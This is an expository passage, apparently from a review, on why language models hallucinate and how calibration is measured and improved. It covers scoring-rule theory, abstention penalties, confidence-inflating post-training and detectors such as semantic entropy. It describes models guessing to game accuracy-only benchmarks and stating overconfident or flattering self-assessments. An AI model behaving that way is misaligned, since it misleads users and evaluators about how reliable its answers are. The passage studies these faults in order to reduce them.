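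A true statement below the cut-off is also misclassified. Suppose such statements make up 50% of real text and therefore 25% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also gives 50% of its probability to statements below the cut-off. The true ones have a total probability of at most V/E, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of the 50% must go to falsehoods.

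For example, suppose text mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and a base model has learned 500 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each birthday it has learned a probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the other half of its probability evenly over the remaining 500 × 365 = 182,500 statements, at 1/365,000 each. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364,000, so the classifier wrongly rejects the 500 true statements the model hasn't learned, which make up a quarter of the test. Since δ is zero, the generation error must be at least 2 × 0.25 − 1/364, or 49.7%. The actual generation error is 0.5 × 364/365, or 49.9%.

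Pretraining tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ measures how fast the training loss would change if all the probabilities above the cut-off were scaled up or down together. Whenever δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower that loss, and training should find it if the model is flexible enough.

For arbitrary facts, they derive a bound from the singleton rate that also works for birthdays:

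error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, a calibrated model must give a wrong birthday in at least 19% of its responses. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum is 8%, and with 10,000 there is no guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

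This version assumes that the training data are true, that users' questions resemble those in the data, and that each answer is random and independent of the others. Real training data contain errors, which should raise the model's error rate, while patterns among the facts would lower it. The proof doesn't depend on how the model is built, and it holds even if the training data include "I don't know".

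Models can also make errors when they aren't missing any facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues treat V3's error as a case of a model poorly suited to the task, since models process tokens rather than letters.

### What the bounds don't imply

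The theorems don't show that assistants must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know". The model in the birthday example could also avoid all errors by stating only the 500 birthdays it knows. It would then predict text less well, because it would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up 50% of real text. As a result, δ would be 0.5 and the bound would fall below zero.

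Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data can't remove the problem as long as the model gives probability to such statements. But that setting has no prompts, and the model can't tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true, so the result doesn't cover an assistant that looks up a fact in a document or works it out from a rule.

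Calibration over text also differs from calibration of stated confidence. Suppose the model in the birthday example names a random date for someone it knows nothing about and adds that it is 0.3% confident. Its stated confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, although the date is nearly always wrong. If it states only the birthdays it knows, with 100% confidence, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its calibration over text is poor. So the theorems allow a model to both avoid falsehoods and state its confidence accurately. They also don't explain why assistants state too much confidence.

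Errors that come from missing facts should often change when the question is repeated, because the model spreads its probability over many answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The bounds assume that the training data are true, so they don't cover the stable errors that come from learned falsehoods.

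### Why tests reward guessing

Assistants can abstain but still guess, which Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame on the way developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score even when p is 1%. Nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may grade that answer lower than a response with factual errors.

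*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, illustrates the problem by comparing two OpenAI models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When prompted always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison came from declining to answer.

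This argument proves that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't show how much today's assistants guess because of scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations matter because developers use the scores to choose models and training methods. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating their effects experimentally.

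### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

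Giving t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive. This form has a simple link to the Brier score. Suppose a model answers whenever the threshold is below its confidence c, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

(1 + y − (c − y)²)/2

The squared term is the Brier score for that answer. Testing at a single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above it, but testing at many thresholds rewards accurate confidence over the whole scale.

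Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. To see which scoring would encourage caution, they had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55 under a stated penalty of one point per wrong answer. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score rose for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

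Caution also improved scores when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models. Gemini's score, for example, rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The penalty therefore removes the reward for guessing even when it is not stated. Telling a model about the penalty tests whether the model can adjust to it. All four models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. Without the consistency check, each would have scored better at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 by never answering.

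### Whether new scoring would be enough

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that changing incentives cannot eliminate hallucination. In their view, a transformer, the design behind most language models, has to continue the text and has no internal signal for what it doesn't know. They propose an external checker that blocks any claim it can't verify against a structured database, and report that it stopped every false answer in their tests.

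Their result supports external checking where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't show that incentives are useless. A model can also continue a text with "I don't know", and GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Evidence also suggests that models have some usable sign of their own ignorance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 questions and then let them decline the same questions. Confidence predicted when they declined, and in one model it causally influenced the decision.

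A more practical objection is that test scores may not affect training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports new scoring rules but notes that they directly change training only where a test is also used as training data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right.

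Models may also ignore the threshold rule. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models from different stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the option to abstain but hardly at all to the penalty for errors, so reporting only the 91% rate would have wrongly suggested that they were following the rule.

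Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. Moon also showed the models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Even then, the threshold barely affected their choices. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the stated penalty rose, and their scores turned negative. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that penalties stated in prompts also had little effect on leading models, but training with penalties changed how often models abstained.

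Even a model that followed stated thresholds perfectly would need a default, because users rarely state one, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. No single penalty suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while inventing a lift's weight limit could kill someone.

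## How training changes a model's confidence

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that these stages, together called post-training, can damage calibration. On part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the probabilities that the base version of GPT-4 gave to the answer options closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, the match was much worse. OpenAI didn't say which stage was responsible.

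### Which stage does the damage

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models from different stages of training on open-ended questions. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", for example, the confidence was 70%. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer.

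One explanation for good calibration in base models is that pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, which penalizes a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. As in Kalai and colleagues' argument, a model that is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident could lower its penalty by shifting some probability away from those answers. To do this, the model must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same rule, but preference training doesn't. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, was clearly miscalibrated. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

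Post-training can also improve a model's confidence estimates. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions on all three of the paper's confidence measures. A later study found the opposite for two Qwen3 models, so the effect seems to depend on the test and the measure as well as the training.

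### The chat format and a model's "own" answers

That later study is by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Assistants normally see a conversation in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in this format, so the format itself might have caused the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore ran post-trained models both with and without it. They used a small and a large model from each of three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) and read the token probabilities of the four options on MMLU questions. These are averages over the six models:

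| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training accounts for about five-sixths of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format accounts for the rest. The comparison treats post-training as a single step, so it can't show whether preference training caused the increase.

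The researchers then asked the models explicitly for their confidence, in three ways. The first, Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), asks the model to judge an answer and uses the probability it assigns to the token "true". The second asked for a percentage, and the third for one of seven ratings from "very low" to "very high", scored at equal steps from 0 to 1. The models judged all four options in turn, so only a quarter of the answers they judged were right. With percentages, average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in the chat format, so base models' good calibration doesn't extend to the numbers they state.

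In the main experiment, the same answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| Method | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 | +0.077 |
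| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 | +0.087 |
| Verbal rating | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 | +0.113 |

The study's figure of "up to 26%" is the average difference in verbal ratings across the six models, measured in points on the confidence scale. The difference ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama to 46 for the larger Qwen3. The average difference was in the same direction on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options.

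Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model implicitly treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. They lower ECE without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's and then asking how likely it is to be right, but much of the overconfidence remains. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

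It is less clear whether the remedy helps to find errors. When three-quarters of the answers are wrong and confidence is too high, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve ECE. The study didn't use AUROC, which would show whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones any better. In the multiple-choice test, the answers presented to the model as its own included options it would never have chosen. Michael and colleagues likewise told models in their HaluEval test that supplied answers were their own, so the same bias may have raised confidence there.

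### How preference ratings can reward assurance

In a common form of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score R, and its training minimizes

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The assistant then learns to produce answers with high scores. If raters can't easily check the facts, they may prefer an assured answer to a hedged one, and the reward model may learn to score assurance itself.

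Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour answers that express high confidence. They took pairs of answers already labelled preferred or rejected and attached a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When the two answers were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even if it was a rejected answer. The models chose rejected answers over preferred ones much more often when the rejected answers had high scores and the preferred ones had low scores.

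This shows a bias in the reward models, but not where it comes from. Their training data rarely contain confidence scores, so the models can't have learned the bias simply from people's ratings of such scores. They may have generalized from an assured tone. Leng and colleagues also compared two assistants before and after preference training. The assistants' stated confidence was spread across the scale before training and mostly near the top afterwards.

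One of their two repairs retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On school mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE of a small Llama model by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The other repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score r:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

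Here, s is the stated confidence, which is not included in the reward model's input when it scores the answer. If an answer scores 0.6 above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.48 to the reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.48. If an answer scores 0.6 below average, the signs reverse.

Both repairs are easy to apply because they don't require anyone to know the right answers. But they tie confidence to the reward model's score, which may be high for a well-written falsehood. The formula also rewards exaggeration, as does a score based on the absolute difference between stated confidence and outcome, because the highest expected reward always comes from stating 100% or 0%.

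### A reward for honest probabilities

For questions with known answers, developers can reward a model for correctness, usually with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, and its overconfidence grew.

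Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

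p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. The best confidence to state is therefore the true probability. With that confidence the expected reward is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has an incentive to choose its best answer. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards at two confidence levels are:

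| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

Claiming 95% gains about 0.16 when the answer is right and loses about 0.54 when it is wrong.

The reward for correctness keeps a model from scoring better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would average −0.24. Adding the correctness reward y raises the honest attempt's average to 0.36 and leaves the deliberate error at 0. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule, the honest attempt would average 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, and the deliberate error would again score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for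 bounded proper rules, suitably scaled, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. It answered each question several times, and the training algorithm made responses with above-average rewards more probable. The unfamiliar tasks in the table are six other sets of questions, on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

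| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the familiar task with little loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, but at an AUROC of 0.69, many confident errors remain. The answer's token probability in the model trained only for correctness discriminated slightly better on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72, but this fell to 0.60 on the unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, the RLCR model was sometimes highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another.

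The new reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.09. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to write one only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

Ma and colleagues object that the two parts of the reward work against each other during training. They prove that when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, the change that most improves accuracy makes calibration worse. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which describes the best final behaviour, not how training reaches it. Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, separately rewards the reasoning for accuracy and the confidence statement for calibration. In their tests, it beat RLCR's accuracy by 4.3%. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized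 Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later compared the methods on Qwen3-8B and found no such advantage. On mathematics, accuracy was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with the correctness reward alone. The conflict may be real, but how much it harms accuracy evidently depends on the set-up.

### Fine-tuning and training to abstain

A model can be trained with a Brier penalty without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model directly on the probabilities it gives to the possible confidence levels. The paper proves that its score is proper, but leaves open how well the method extends to complex conversations.

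Other methods try to recover the calibration that a model had before preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses further fine-tuning that takes calibration into account. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the paper attributes the damage to preference training leading models to ignore other answers that might be right, and so to put too much probability on one. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to correct a post-trained model's, without labelled answers. With a small Gemma base model, this method reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21% to 7%.

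Developers can instead train a model to abstain by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer, as in the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. This gives the user a simpler signal but less information. At a threshold of 50%, the user can't tell an answer given with 55% confidence from one given with 99%. A stated probability lets each user choose a cut-off. Abstention also needs separate training, because improving a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make it better at abstaining. Damani and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, on which training for reasoning often made models worse at declining questions they should not have answered.

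### Does longer reasoning help?

The effect of reasoning on calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence. Token probabilities tend to become too high after reasoning, as in Michael and colleagues' tests. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made token probabilities less well calibrated in most cases, and in one case expected calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But when confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

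Agreement among a model's repeated answers can also understate its accuracy. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of attempts reached it, so the models were underconfident by this measure. This fits the theory, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict the distribution of its answers in advance.

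Most of the evidence that reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence comes from comparing different models. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam. Reasoning models were also better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval. But the models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

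In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) varied how long one model, Llama-3.1-8B, reasoned about 47 trick questions. They argue that a model can commit to a wrong idea early and grow more confident as it writes more in support of it. Their results don't support this, because expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. They also report that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every length. Both results can't be true of the same answers, because ECE can't be smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Fewer than half of their 1,368 requests produced a usable response. The idea remains plausible, but this experiment is not good evidence for it.

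Long reasoning may be a warning sign, since models often write more when a question is hard. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined methods that discard reasoning with low token probabilities, and found that much of what they detect is the length of the reasoning. Shorter reasoning is more often correct, but this doesn't mean that cutting reasoning short would improve the answer.

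*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to think at length made them acknowledge uncertainty more often. However, these acknowledgements were often unrelated, or negatively related, to whether the answer was right. Well-calibrated confidence was among the best signs of a right answer.

The timing of a model's confidence report also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to report their confidence both before and after reasoning. The report before reasoning estimates how often the model can solve the question, so its training target is the share of several attempts that succeed. The report after reasoning is about one particular answer, so its training target is whether that answer is right.

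### Whether the gains carry over to new subjects

Calibration training often helps on new subjects, but less than on familiar ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested its stated confidence on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions.

| Training | ECE: mathematics | ECE: general | AUROC: mathematics | AUROC: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
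| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

RLCR more than halved calibration error on mathematics but reduced it by only a third on general questions. AUROC on general questions barely changed, so most of the improvement there came from the model lowering its confidence rather than getting better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

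Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the narrow range of confidence levels that models state before this training begins. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. The push on each confidence level is

π × (u − average u)

where π is how often the model states that level and u is the level's expected reward. A level that the model states 1% of the time gets only a fiftieth of the push that an equally good level gets if the model states it half the time. Confidence therefore stays bunched near the top. After RLCR, accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 10% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports similar bunching after both RLCR and DCPO, and avoids it by reading confidence from the model's output probabilities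 instead of having the model write a number.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own score, 1 if right or 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the average target across all 50 is still 0.6. The fine-tuning data contain equal numbers of answers at every target level, so the model learns to use the whole scale. CalibSFT also helped on general questions, but ECE there remained about twice as high as on mathematics. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's calibration training for people had similarly uneven effects on other tasks.

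A separate model that judges answers can also work with new systems. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), such a model improved both calibration and discrimination for models trained with DCPO, but its benefits became less consistent as RLCR training continued.

Further training can undo gains in calibration even when a model keeps its skills. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), which shares its title with Tomov and colleagues' paper, studied a method meant to let models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. After training on tool use and then on chemistry, the model's ECE on chemistry questions was 0.513. Developers therefore need to measure calibration after each round of training.

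## Detecting errors from a model's outputs

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can look for signs of error in its output. Some detectors need only the text of the model's answers. Others also need token probabilities, which companies don't always disclose.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None |
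| Stated confidence | Text | A few extra words |
| P(True) | The probability of one token | One short request |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | Up to 20 more answers, plus a check of every sentence against each of them |
| Semantic entropy | Text, with token probabilities optional | About ten more answers, plus comparisons between them |

### Token probabilities and direct questions

Token probabilities cost nothing extra because the model computes them anyway. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain why they should help. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives most of its probability to "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it spreads its probability over many professions and may well pick a wrong one. They scored each sentence in two ways, where p is the probability of a token and J is the number of tokens:

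average score = −(1/J) × Σ ln p

maximum score = the largest value of −ln p in the sentence

The average score carries the same information as the geometric mean that Kim and Kang used. The maximum score identifies the least likely token, which helps when only a name or a date is in doubt. For example, a sentence might have four tokens with a probability of 95% and a fifth, the year, with 20%. The geometric mean is still 70%, but the maximum score is 1.61, compared with 0.05 for each of the other tokens.

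In long reasoning, a token's probability also depends on what the model has already written. In *LoRU*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the token probabilities of the same answer with and without an earlier reasoning step in the prompt. The earlier step raised the model's confidence in 64% of 1,042 cases, and such shifts occurred even when they had planted a wrong answer in that step. They therefore rank each token's uncertainty against that of the tokens just before it and focus on those that stand out. This improved AUROC in 50 of 65 comparisons, with an average relative gain of 5.5%.

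Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True), a method in which a model judges whether an answer is true. Models had more trouble judging their own answers, which they tended to rate as plausible. Their judgments improved when they were first shown several of their other answers to the same question, though this requires generating those answers. Similarly, participants in Koriat and colleagues' study became more realistic in their confidence after writing down a reason against their choice.

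Asking for a number works with any chatbot, but models' round figures leave many right and wrong answers tied.

### Checking an answer against new ones

SelfCheckGPT relies on the idea that a model's answers should agree when it has learned the facts and contradict one another when it is inventing them. The user asks the same question up to 20 more times and checks each sentence of the first answer against each new answer. In the most accurate version, a language model reads one new answer at a time and judges whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, and a higher score means the sentence is more likely to be false. If 14 of 20 new answers support a sentence, five don't and one check gives no clear reply, the score is 5.5/20, or 0.275.

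Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand for accuracy. About 73% contained something false, counting errors regardless of how confident the wording was. SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with 0.58 for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities.

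The passages averaged eight sentences, so using 20 new answers required about 160 checks per passage. With four new answers, which required only about 32 checks, the correlation was still 0.76. A version that needs less computation replaces the language model with a small program trained to recognise contradictions, and its correlation was 0.74 with 20 new answers. Outside evidence worked best, raising the correlation to 0.86 when the checker was given the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the new answers.

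### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) focus on confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

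Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore form one group when the question asks for the capital of France.
3. Estimate the probability P of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

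semantic entropy = −Σ P × ln P

The full version adds up the token-based probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. A simpler version needs only the answers' text and sets P to the group's share of the ten answers. The two versions performed about equally well. Without the grouping step, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers, and the model would look uncertain when only its wording varied.

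With the simpler version, ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 give

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80

in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

| How the ten answers split | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy describes the whole set of sampled answers, so it doesn't directly estimate whether a particular answer is right. Ten answers that split 5–5 by meaning have lower entropy than ten that split 7–2–1, even though the most common answer has more support in the 7–2–1 split. In that split, the user also gets the same warning whether the answer shown is the one that came up seven times or the one that came up once.

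The grouping step also takes time. A program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and checks entailment in both directions. Ten answers with the same meaning need 18 checks, and ten with different meanings need up to 90. The program can also group answers wrongly. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the program put the two dates in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

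To check a longer text, Farquhar and colleagues first break it into separate claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the model that wrote the text answers each question three more times. The claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method found false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

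Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions, with single-sentence answers. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activity.

These results include every kind of wrong answer, but Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address errors a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) extends this objection to most uncertainty methods, arguing that they measure the consistency of a model's answers rather than their correctness.

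### Later comparisons

Semantic entropy has usually scored lower in comparisons by other teams. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that semantic entropy, with ten samples per question, had an average AUROC over three sets of questions of 0.76 for a small Llama model and 0.71 for a small Mistral model.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including summaries, computer code and instructions for using software tools. Their main tests used four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Here are the AUROC scores of five methods based on outputs, averaged over the four models:

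| Method | Questions | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

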